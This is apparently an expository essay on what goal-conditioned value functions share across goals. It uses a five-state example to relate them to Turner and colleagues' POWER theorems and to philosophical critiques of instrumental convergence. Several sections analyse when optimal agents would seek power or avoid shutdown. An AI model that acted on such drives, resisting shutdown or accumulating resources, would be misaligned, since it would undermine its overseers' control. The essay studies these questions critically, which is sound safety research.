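# What Goal-Conditioned Value Functions Share Across Goals, and How It Relates to Formal Power

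## Values, goals and a five-state example

A goal-conditioned value function, usually a neural network, estimates how well an agent can reach any given goal from any given state. Some states are good starting points for almost any goal, and others are bad for nearly all of them. Does learning to reach many goals teach an agent that some states are good in general? Part of the answer is mathematical, because a value averaged over goals looks much like the formal definitions of power that AI safety theorists use. One example is Turner and co-authors' POWER, which averages an agent's best achievable value over many reward functions. The rest of the answer depends on what information trained networks contain and how agents act on it.

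### A small world and some terms

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from numerical rewards. The example world has five states. A hub, H, connects both ways to three rooms, A, B and C, and a one-way door leads from H to a dead end, D. At each step the agent can move along one of these connections or stay put.

Each of the five places is a state, a description of the agent's situation that is complete enough to determine what can happen next. An action is a choice the agent can make in a state, such as going from H to B. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. After each action, the environment produces a next state and a reward, which is a number. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time.

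The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the total reward finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours quick routes. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.9 plans as though it had about ten steps left.

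The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π]

The optimal value V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following π afterward, and Q*(s, a) is the action value under the best policy. An agent that has Q* can act optimally without a model of the environment by choosing the action with the highest value in its current state.

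An agent that does not know its world has to estimate these numbers from experience. It could wait until an attempt is over and add up the rewards, but single attempts vary a lot and such estimates are noisy. Temporal-difference learning updates after every step instead. Having gone from s to s′ and received r, the agent nudges its old estimate towards a target made partly from its own later estimate:

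V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Murphy traces the process, in a version that estimates Q*, through a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end, only one of which gives a reward of 1. All estimates start at zero and γ is 0.9. In the first episode the agent eventually leaves by the rewarded exit, and only the estimate for that final move changes, rising to 1. In the second episode the estimate for moving towards that exit from the middle cell rises to 0.9, and in the third the estimate for the same move from the far cell rises to 0.81. Value spreads backwards from the reward one state at a time, so the middle cell gains value even though it gives no reward itself.

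### One function for every goal

A goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) takes the goal as a second input and gives the expected discounted success at goal g when the agent starts from state s. In the simplest version, which Murphy uses, a goal is a single state and the reward is 1 when the agent is in it and 0 otherwise. Goals can be much looser. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact representation of what to achieve, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained in a video game on goals such as collecting a piece of wood or crafting a diamond pickaxe, each of which many different states would satisfy. In the five-state world, each goal is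 one of the five places.

According to *ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), Kaelbling showed in 1993 how an agent could use each observed step to update its estimates for several goals, and in 2015 Schaul and co-authors introduced universal value function approximators (UVFAs), single networks that take both state and goal as input. Researchers often call the network that estimates value the critic, to distinguish it from the policy, which picks the actions.

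Changing the goal changes the reward but not the environment. The door into D is one-way whether the agent's goal is B or C. V(s, B) and V(s, C) are therefore values for different goals in the same environment, and any feature of that environment that affects the agent's prospects in general will affect both.

### First arrival and occupancy

Researchers reward goal-reaching in two main ways, and the difference affects almost every later calculation. Under the first-arrival convention the agent receives 1 on first reaching g and the episode ends there. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, state the consequence: the value is the expectation of γ^T, where T is the number of steps until the first arrival. In a deterministic world, where each action has one certain result, the best policy takes the shortest route, and

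V*(s, g) = γ^d(s, g)

with d(s, g) the smallest number of steps from s to g. An agent already at its goal has d = 0 and value 1. If no route exists the agent never arrives, and the value is 0. For the five-state world at γ = 0.9 this gives:

| Start | Goal H | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Goal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
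| C | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every value in the row for H is at least 0.9. Outside A's own column, each value in the row for A is 0.9 times the value in the row for H, because every route out of A begins with a step to H. This is a special case of a rule that Jeon and Lee use to train their critic. For any intermediate state w, V*(s, g) is at least V*(s, w) × V*(w, g), and the two sides are equal when w lies on a shortest route from s to g, as H does for any two rooms.

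An agent can reach D from H as easily as it can reach any of the rooms, but from D it cannot reach any other state. Temporal distance, the number of steps from one state to another, need not be the same in both directions. The column for D therefore describes how easily an agent can reach D, while the row for D describes which goals it can reach from there. Whether a state is good in general depends on its row.

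When transitions are random, a first-arrival value depends on both the distance to the goal and the chance of reaching it. At γ = 0.9, a value of 0.81 may mean certain arrival in two steps, or a 90 per cent chance of arriving in one step and no chance afterwards, since both give 0.9 × 0.9. *SUN* (2026) proves that the probability of arriving within n steps is at least V − γ^(n+1), so a value of 0.81 ensures a roughly even chance of arrival within ten steps.

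Under the occupancy convention, the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal, and the agent earns 1 for every step it spends there. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the objective as going to the goal and staying there. In the five-state world the agent can always stay, so once it arrives it collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10. This multiplies every entry in the table by ten and changes nothing else.

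This agreement depends on the agent being able to stay at the goal. For a fixed goal and a fixed policy, the occupancy value from s is the first-arrival value from s multiplied by the occupancy value from the goal itself. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) proves lemmas that connect the two quantities in this way, through the time of first arrival. If the agent could not stay still in H or in the rooms, the first-arrival values would not change, because the shortest routes would be the same. But an agent with goal A would have to shuttle between A and H, collecting 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, while an agent with goal D could stay in the dead end and collect the full 10. From H, the first-arrival value would still be 0.9 for both goals, but the occupancy value would be 9 for goal D and about 4.7 for goal A, because the agent could stay in D but not in A.

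The same difference matters in robotics. Bohlinger and Peters point out that an agent can learn to overshoot, reaching the target region briefly and then leaving it. Their method therefore trains a critic to predict both the time of first arrival and the time spent near the goal. It was the only self-supervised method they tested that taught a simulated four-legged robot to hold a commanded speed or position.

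Papers differ in how they scale values and in whether the episode ends at the goal, which can mislead a reader who compares their numbers. Eysenbach and colleagues multiply the reward by 1 − γ, which turns the occupancy value into a probability (strictly, a probability density when states are continuous). It is the chance of finding the agent at the goal at a randomly chosen future moment, with near moments more likely to be chosen than distant ones. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) leaves the factor out, so its values are larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). In *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, Yang and Pajarinen (2025) describe the goal-conditioned value function as a measure of distance if the episode ends at the goal and as a scaled probability if it does not.

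The other variation gives the agent a penalty of −1 for every step until it arrives. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the resulting optimal value in a deterministic world as −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ). In the example, a goal one step away is worth −1, a goal two steps away −1.9 and an unreachable goal −10. This is the first-arrival value multiplied by a positive constant and shifted, so it ranks states identically, and conclusions about first arrival carry over to it.

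### Learning from goals the agent did not choose

Under any of these conventions, an agent that keeps missing its goal has almost nothing to learn from. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) addressed this by treating a state that the agent actually reached as if it had been the goal. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net but would have scored had the net been further right. This relabelling is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not what those actions do. If an agent heads from A to B but goes through the one-way door by mistake, its failed attempt still shows how to get from A to D in two steps. In a test where the agent had to flip the bits of a string one at a time until it matched a target, a standard learner solved strings of up to 13 bits, and the same learner with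 relabelling solved strings of up to 50. Matthews and colleagues go further and use every step to update the estimates for every goal in a fixed set, which contains 512 goals in their larger task. Relabelling also affects which pairs of state and goal the critic sees. A path that begins in D only ever reaches D, so relabelling with reached states alone never pairs D with H, A, B or C. The four zeros in D's row have to come from the agent's original goals or from goals drawn at random. Yang and Pajarinen find that drawing random goals uniformly creates many unreachable pairs and makes the resulting policy worse.

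### Means and ends

The example matters for AI safety because H is valuable as a means. When the goal is B, the agent gets no reward for being in H, which has value only because it is on the way to B. But H is on the way to so many states that an agent trained on every goal might come to prefer states like it in general. In a richer world, the equivalents of H would be things like money, access to computers, or not being switched off. The worry is that the agent would come to treat these means as ends, and so have a default drive to seek them when its current goal gives it no reason to. Murphy gives a simple example of a means displacing an end, in which a soccer-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. There the designer rewards the means directly. Goal-conditioned training does not, and correct values would not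 produce a default drive. An agent in A whose goal is A compares 1 for staying with 0.9 for going back to H, and stays. The drive would have to come from something else, such as errors in the critic's estimates, or situations in which the goal is missing or unlike any the agent met in training.

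## Theorems on power as average optimal value

The claim that H is a better place to be than D, almost whatever the goal, has a mathematical version. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from some philosophers' view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with most things a person might want, and a prisoner has little power because confinement gets in the way of most of them. The paper applies this idea to finite Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent's environment. The model specifies a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

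### Average optimal value and its correction

In this model a reward function R assigns one number to each state, and V*_R(s) is the most that an agent starting in s can expect to collect under R. It measures how well the agent can do by one standard. To measure how well it can do by many, Turner and colleagues average over a distribution 𝒟 of reward functions:

average optimal value of s = E_{R∼𝒟}[V*_R(s)]

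The agent follows the best policy for each reward function separately, and the resulting values are then averaged. If the reward functions were averaged first, a distribution that treats all states alike would give every state the same reward, and H and D would be equal.

Suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and that γ is 0.9. An agent in D can only stay there, so it expects 1/2 at every step, for a discounted total of 5. An agent in H collects H's reward, which is 1/2 on average, then moves to whichever of the five states has the highest reward and stays there. The highest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), which is 5/6 for five states, so the expected discounted total is 1/2 + 9 × 5/6 = 8.

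As a measure of power this number has two faults. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which the agent has no control. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1: at γ = 0.99 the values for H and D are 83 and 50. The quantity that Turner and colleagues call POWER corrects both:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state. The weights on the remaining steps, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front divides by that sum. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the reward per future step, on the same scale as the rewards. It is (8 − 0.5)/9 = 5/6 for H and (5 − 0.5)/9 = 1/2 for D. Both values hold at every discount factor because γ cancels.

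Turner and colleagues prove that POWER never exceeds the expected value of the highest reward anywhere in the environment, and that a state reaches this bound if the agent can get from it to every state in one step with certainty and can stay in each of them. H meets this condition, so no state has higher POWER. The rooms have slightly less, because an agent in A has to spend a step in H on its way to B, C or D. At γ = 0.9 the POWER of A is about 0.81, and unlike that of H it changes with γ.

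Turner and colleagues' own example contains a terminal state, which an agent can never leave, and two small regions. The terminal state has POWER 1/2, like D. In the right-hand region, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It can choose whichever state has the higher reward, so the POWER of its starting state is 2/3. In the left-hand region, the agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but it cannot stay in the neighbour. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the best the agent can do is alternate between the two. The POWER of its starting state is therefore (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. The same alternation lowers occupancy values when an agent cannot stay at its goal. POWER depends on which states an agent can stay in as well as on which it can reach.

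### What "most" counts

These figures all depend on one distribution of rewards, and a different distribution can reverse their order. If the only reward is in D, then D has POWER 1, the maximum, while A has 0.9 because the agent needs an extra step to reach D. Showing that A is more powerful than D in general requires a comparison that does not depend on choosing a favourable distribution.

Turner and colleagues get one by relabelling. They take a reward function, or a distribution over reward functions, and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way. They call the resulting collection its orbit. The function that pays 1 in D and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of five members, one for each state that could hold the reward. Here is how A and D compare under each, at γ = 0.9:

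| The reward is in | POWER of A | POWER of D |
|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 1 |

Four members of the orbit favour A and one favours D. The theorem shows that no starting rewards could make more members favour D than A. From D, the agent's only option is to stay there for ever. Its options from A include staying in A for ever, so the options at A contain a copy of the options at D, under a relabelling that swaps the two states.

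1. Suppose some distribution 𝒟 gives D more POWER than A.
2. Swap the rewards of A and D, and call the result 𝒟′. Whatever an agent could earn from D under 𝒟, it can now earn from A under 𝒟′ by taking the copied option. So A has at least as much POWER under 𝒟′ as D had under 𝒟.
3. Swapping twice restores the original, so the same reasoning runs from 𝒟′ back to 𝒟. It follows that D has no more POWER under 𝒟′ than A had under 𝒟.
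4. By assumption A had less than D under 𝒟. Putting the inequalities together, D has less POWER than A under 𝒟′.
5. Every distribution in the orbit that favours D therefore has a partner that favours A, and no two of them share a partner.

In the table, the row in which D wins is paired with the row with the reward in A. The proof works for any two states where the options at one contain a copy of the options at the other, as long as applying the relabelling twice restores the original labels, as a swap does. Turner and colleagues only require the copy to cover the options that are strictly best for some reward function.

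"Most" here means only that, for every starting distribution, at least as many members of its orbit strictly favour A as strictly favour D. Ties count for neither side, and there can be many of them. If every state has reward 1 except for one with reward 0, then A is strictly favoured when D has the 0, and the other four members of the orbit are ties. Still, at least half of any orbit gives A at least as much POWER as D. But the count weights all relabellings equally, and Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some may be likelier to occur than others. The theorem doesn't give the probability that a real agent has a particular reward function. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, as in the uniform example, relabelling changes nothing, so the orbit has a single member and the inequality holds for that distribution itself.

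The theorem is about the value of states, so drawing conclusions about what agents do takes a further step. Turner and colleagues prove that, at certain forks where one branch contains a copy of the other, the larger branch is optimal for at least as many relabellings as the smaller one. They also prove that optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of lasting states when agents care only about their long-run average reward. For these agents, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most relabellings if the environment represents shutdown as a single state with no exit and other lasting states are available.

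An action that leads to a state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' counterexamples, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4, from which the agent can reach three lasting states, and another leads to a state with POWER 2/3, from which it can reach only two of the three. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. The second action leads more directly to the two shared states, so the first is better only when the third state has the highest reward.

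POWER also assumes an agent that always finds the best policy. It would be odd to say that a person has the power to win the lottery just because some policy has them buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant that uses the policies an agent would in fact follow for each reward function. In their example, the agent could reach five end states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that has found three of the end states scores 3/4, and one that knows all five scores 5/6. The values of an imperfect goal-conditioned agent, averaged over goals, are closer to this variant than to POWER.

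Turner and colleagues noticed the connection with goal-conditioned learning in their review of earlier research. They remark that the UVFAs of Schaul and co-authors learn regularities across value functions, which suggests that "some states are valuable for many different reward functions (i.e. powerful)". They do not measure this in a trained network.

### Menus and mutual information

Economists had a similar measure long before. In 1979 David Kreps studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Suppose that such a person never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it, and also meets one consistency condition: if adding some items to a menu makes no difference, then adding them still makes no difference once the menu has grown in other ways. Kreps proved that the person then ranks menus as though they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by the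 best item on it for each taste, summed over the list:

value(menu) = Σ_taste max_{item in menu} U(item, taste)

Average optimal value has the same form. The reward functions correspond to the tastes, and the ways an agent can move through the environment from s correspond to the menu. Kreps's diners do not yet know what they will want, so a longer menu is worth something to them now. In Turner and colleagues' theory, the agent knows its reward function and only the observer is uncertain, so an agent that wants to be in A has no use for the way to B. A goal-conditioned agent waiting for its next goal is uncertain in the same way as the diners, so it could reasonably prefer H.

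Empowerment, from information theory, is a second measure related to power. Turner and colleagues use the definition from Salge and co-authors, in which the empowerment of a state over n steps is the maximum possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the state it observes n steps later. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much finding out one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. In the five-state world, one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits for H, 1 bit for each room and 0 for D.

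Over two steps, a room has the same empowerment as H, because an agent can reach any state from A in two moves. But H still has higher POWER, 0.83 against 0.81 when γ is 0.9, because an agent that starts in H reaches the best state sooner. Turner and colleagues give sharper cases, in which a state's empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even. If an agent in a corridor has to step into one of two rooms and then straight back, the corridor's empowerment is 1 bit for odd n and 0 for even n, so it does not converge as n grows. With uniform rewards, the corridor's POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

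Empowerment can also miss choices that the agent makes along the way. In two worlds simplified from a pair that Turner and colleagues draw, the agent first moves to one of two middle states and then to one of two end states, where it stays. In the first world each middle state leads to only one end state, so the first move determines the end state. In the second the agent can go from either middle state to either end state. Empowerment at the start is 1 bit in both worlds for every n, since the agent can reach exactly two states in n steps. But in the second world the agent can pick the better middle state and the better end state independently. With uniform rewards and γ = 1/2, POWER is 37/60 in the first world and 40/60 in the second. Turner and colleagues accept that measuring influence over whole paths instead of single future states could fix this problem with empowerment.

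### From useful to sought

Bostrom and others have argued that advanced AI systems would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any final goal. Turner and colleagues wrote their theorems to make this thesis, known as instrumental convergence, precise. The philosophers Thorstad and Gallow doubt that we can learn much from the theorems about what an agent would be motivated to do.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful from the claim that seeking it would be rational. Great wealth would serve most of Gallow's ends, but Gallow does not pursue it, because it would take too much time and the attempt might fail. Gallow adds that if power just means the cost-free ability to pursue one's ends, then it is useful by definition, and cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. The point about wealth applies to POWER, which measures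 the value of being in a state and ignores what it takes to get there, as the detour example shows. It applies less to the theorems about optimal actions, because an optimal policy already accounts for the time and risk involved in reaching a state. However, those theorems apply only where the symmetry holds, and in real choices one branch seldom contains an exact copy of another.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the theorems fall far short of the conclusion drawn from them. A person who finds money useful does not therefore rob a bank, and an argument for catastrophe needs agents that would seek power even at the cost of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorems are mainly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They might explain why an agent that already had terrible goals would be hard to switch off, but they do not show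 that agents will have such goals. Turner and colleagues concede most of this. They present the step from keeping options open to accumulating resources as a conjecture, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers other agents.

Thorstad challenges the counting of states with a thought experiment. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. In each state it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, its options contain a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by the theorem most relabellings favour going in. Thorstad argues that if agents would go in, designers have an easy fix for shutdown avoidance. He argues that if a sophisticated agent would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same,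 the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state also fails.

A defender of the theorems should probably take the second option and replace the bare count of states with the number of states that the agent's possible goals reward differently. A Dreamland of 99 states with independent uniform rewards has POWER 0.99. If all 99 states share a single reward, its POWER is 1/2, the same as D's. People want many different things from the world outside Dreamland, and few care which Dreamland state an agent is in. This rescues the argument about shutdown, but it relies on knowing which goals are likely, which the theorem was meant to avoid.

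Thorstad's third objection is that relabelling rewards has no effect on anyone's motives, because an agent maximises its own values and not a permutation of them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her was not lucky to avoid the reverse preference, since nothing in their upbringing made it a real possibility. Thorstad had already made a related argument about designers in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Because the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who choose the reward function, they show at most that those people should use some judgement. Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they answer that it may be hard to find one that does not also encourage harmful power-seeking. This is an empirical claim, which they do not prove.

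Thorstad's objection that the alternatives play no role in the agent's development does not apply to goal-conditioned training. The five goals in the example world are the five relabellings of a single reward function, and the same network is trained on all of them. The orbit is then a set of goals the agent has practised, and "most relabellings" can mean most of its training goals. The objection still applies to the agent's behaviour at any one moment, when it has one goal and, if its estimates are correct, no reason to care about the others.

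### Random desires and sets of plans

Gallow also asks what we could predict from instrumental rationality alone about an agent with random desires. The agent, Sia, assigns a degree of satisfaction to every way the world could turn out. Gallow assumes that these degrees have the same average for every outcome, are symmetric around that average, and are independent. Then, for any two courses of action, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. The same holds for plans if she settles on a complete plan at the start and keeps to it. For example, if one plan begins by gathering resources and another does not, she is equally likely to prefer either.

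A commenter on an earlier version, Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, replied that this compares the wrong things, because nearly all of the best plans can begin the same way even when any two particular plans are evenly matched. Suppose an agent in state A of the five-state world has a random single-state goal. The goal is as likely to be A as B, but four of the five possible goals require the agent to go to H first, so it leaves A four times out of five.

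Gallow accepts that random desires favour choices that lead to more choices, which is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. In his Take or Wait case, Sia, whose desires are random, can accept today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes and nothing else to tell the plans apart, she takes the first prize only about one time in ten. But Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards power or survival. Sia will probably play Russian roulette if the safe alternative ends the game and surviving a round lets her face the same choice again. The example depends on the safe option leaving her nothing further to decide. Staying alive usually leaves more to decide, which is why people count it as a means to so many ends.

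Gallow's results also show a second bias, towards acts that leave less to chance. It may oppose the first, since the consequences of gaining new abilities are hard to predict. In the discussion of the draft, Gallow admits to not knowing which bias would be stronger in a realistic case. The commenter then proposed a world with no uncertainty, where an early investment in technology makes each later action ten times as effective but leaves the number of available actions unchanged. Neither bias applies there, but the commenter still expected most random goals to favour the investment, though nobody in the discussion proves this.

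Some of the disagreement comes from what Sia's desires can be about. Gallow lets her care about everything, including the route, so she might dislike passing through H. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, and a goal-conditioned reward is narrower still, since it depends only on whether the agent gets to g. Turner and colleagues' setting therefore fits goal-conditioned agents better than Gallow's does. Other commenters objected to Gallow's independence assumption, because anyone who values one outcome will tend to value similar outcomes. The permutation theorem does not need independence, but all the POWER figures for uniform rewards do.

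### Power without rewards over time

Thorstad and Gallow both find gaps in the arguments for instrumental convergence, and Gallow concludes that the thesis is mostly false but contains some truth. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to prove as much of the thesis as holds in general. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. The agent may rank the outcomes in any way and need not add up discounted rewards. From each position in the tree, it can bring about a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and a position gives more power when this set is larger. A random agent maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules nothing out and gives no weight to complete indifference.

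There are several ways for one set of lotteries to be larger than another, and Tarsney proves a different result for each:

| The more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| every lottery the other offers, and more | more often than not |
| more than the other in every direction | almost always |
| every lottery the other offers, and more, after a relabelling of outcomes | at least half the time |
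| more than the other in every direction, after a relabelling of outcomes | more often than not |

The result in the third row is the closest to Turner and colleagues' theorem and the weakest of the four. It applies to choices between quite different prospects, while the results in the first two rows require one position to offer everything the other does, which Tarsney admits hardly ever happens.

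Gallow charges that such results are trivial, but Tarsney points out that they have implications for risk. They imply that an agent offered more in every direction will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. The results also cover familiar examples such as survival. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, so if it could have produced that lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power.

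Tarsney then proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict the choices of every kind of random agent. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with everything except one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on whether agents are easy or hard to please, and agents that learn to reach single states are hard to please. POWER always yields a number because it fixes a distribution of rewards, but that number is a guide only to agents whose goals come from something like that distribution.

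The incompleteness matters less when an agent has a chance of near-total control over what happens. For almost any utility function, having that chance is better than almost any other position. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be most predictive for very capable systems with a real prospect of such control, and much less predictive where many powerful agents hold each other in check. One agent's power in this sense need not reduce another's. If each friend in a group will go along with whatever pizza topping another suggests, they all have absolute power over the order. People compete for power only when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems resemble random draws, and leaves open that training might reliably produce goals for which seeking power is unattractive.

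## Averaging the goal out of a goal-conditioned value function

Computing POWER requires a distribution of reward functions, which a theorist has to supply, whereas goal-conditioned training already has a distribution over goals, because somebody chooses which goals the agent practises. Suppose each state in the five-state world is equally likely to be the goal. Averaging each row of the first-arrival table then gives each state's average goal-reaching value at γ = 0.9, which is 0.92 for H, 0.866 for each room and 0.2 for D. The mean of all twenty-five entries is 0.7436.

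### Splitting the table

Any table of this kind splits into four parts that add up to the original entries:

V(s, g) = m + a(s) + b(g) + c(s, g)

Here m is the overall mean. The state-only part a(s) is the row average minus m, and it is the goal-agnostic component of the value function. The goal-only part b(g) is the column average minus m, and it measures how easy g is to reach from a typical state. The interaction c(s, g) is the remainder, which measures how far the value of s for goal g is above or below m + a(s) + b(g).

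| Place | Average as a start | State-only part | Average as a goal | Goal-only part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.920 | +0.176 | 0.740 | −0.004 |
| A, B or C | 0.866 | +0.122 | 0.704 | −0.040 |
| D | 0.200 | −0.544 | 0.866 | +0.122 |

D is the easiest goal to reach and the worst place to start from, and the split puts these two facts in separate parts. The interaction is largest when the agent is in D and D is also the goal. The other three parts add up to 0.32 there, but the true value is 1, so the interaction is 0.68.

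The state-only parts sum to zero, as do the goal-only parts, and the interaction sums to zero along every row and column. The variance of the table is therefore the sum of the variances of these three parts. The state-only part accounts for 68 per cent of the variance, the goal-only part for 4 per cent and the interaction for 29 per cent (figures are rounded). Knowing the agent's state helps predict an entry in the table much more than knowing its goal.

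Almost all of this comes from the one-way door. If D is removed, H is still the centre of the world and the rooms are still at its edge, but the state-only share falls to 7 per cent. Keeping D and letting the agent walk back out of it has nearly the same effect:

| World | State-only | Goal-only | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way door into D | 68% | 4% | 29% |
| D as an ordinary room with a two-way door | 9% | 9% | 83% |
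| No D | 7% | 7% | 86% |

The result also holds when the dead end makes up much less than a fifth of the world. With 98 rooms around the hub instead of three, the state-only share is 92 per cent with a single dead end and 15 per cent without it.

An agent in A can pursue any goal by stepping to H first, so its value for that goal is at least 0.9 times the value from H, and the same holds in the other direction. The average values of two states that can reach each other in one step therefore differ by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.1 in the example. The gap between H and A is 0.054. Turner and colleagues prove a matching bound for POWER, where the gap is at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. The bound does not apply to H and D, because an agent cannot return from D to H, and the gap between them is 0.72. So an irreversible loss of options increases the size of the shared part of the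 value function far more than a central position does.

A remote state may look nearly as bad as D even if the agent could eventually leave it. If two states are k steps apart in each direction, the bound is 1 − γ^k. For thirty steps at γ = 0.9 that is 0.96, which rules out very little.

### A measure from network science

In a deterministic world, anyone with a map can calculate the average goal-reaching value, because each optimal value depends only on the length of the shortest route. Network scientists have long combined such distances into scores for how central a node is. Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi (2016), in *Centrality Measures in Networks*, define one called decay centrality. A node earns δ for every node one step away, δ² for every node two steps away and so on, where δ is a number between 0 and 1:

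decay centrality of s = Σ_{g≠s} δ^d(s, g)

Set δ equal to γ, and each term is the optimal first-arrival value V*(s, g). With n equally likely goals,

average goal-reaching value of s = (1 + decay centrality of s)/n

where the 1 is for the case in which the agent already stands on its goal. H has a decay centrality of 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, each room has 0.9 + 3 × 0.81 = 3.33, and D has 0. Adding 1 and dividing by five gives back the row averages.

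Decay centrality depends on the direction of the paths. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020) defines it by counting the nodes that lead to a given node. By that definition, D ranks first with 3.33 and H scores 2.7, because every place leads to D and D leads to no other place. This inward version corresponds to the columns of the value table, and the outward version corresponds to the rows.

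Closeness centrality, a better-known relative, is the inverse of the average distance to all other nodes. Without D, it is 1 for H and 0.6 for each room. It breaks down when D is included, because D is infinitely far from every other node. Decay centrality still works because an unreachable goal adds 0, and *Computing Classic Closeness Centrality, at Scale* (2014) notes that it is well defined on directed and disconnected networks. The paper also notes that decay measures reward a node for what is near, whereas closeness penalises it for what is far away.

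When γ is close to 1, γ^d is roughly 1 − (1 − γ)d, so the sum of the values is approximately a constant minus (1 − γ) times the sum of the distances. *On Decay Centrality* (Tsakas, 2016) proves that for δ close enough to 1, a node with higher closeness also has higher decay centrality. The proof covers connected networks with two-way links, that is, worlds without any D.

Bloch and colleagues show that the standard centrality measures all add up weighted statistics about a node's position, much as economists add up discounted utility over time. They call this additivity a strong and narrow assumption. Averaging over goals makes the same assumption, so small gains on many goals can fully offset the permanent loss of one goal, even if someone later wants that goal.

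### When the two averages agree

Average optimal value is an average over reward functions, and average goal-reaching value is an average over goals. For them to be the same number, every reward function in the distribution must pay 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, and each state must be the rewarded one as often as it is the goal. Then

E_R[V*_R(s)] = Σ_g p(g) V*(s, g)

where p(g) is the goal prior.

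The two sides must also treat arrival the same way. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of measuring how much an agent's actions change what it could do. One uses the reachability of every state, and the other uses the best achievable value under a set of arbitrary reward functions. The paper notes that the second generalises the first if there is one reward function per state, which is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and if the agent cannot reach that state again later in the episode. Without the last condition, the reward-based value would include repeat visits, unlike the first-arrival value. In the five-state world, including them only multiplies the averages by ten, to 9.2 for H, 8.66 for the rooms and 2 for D.

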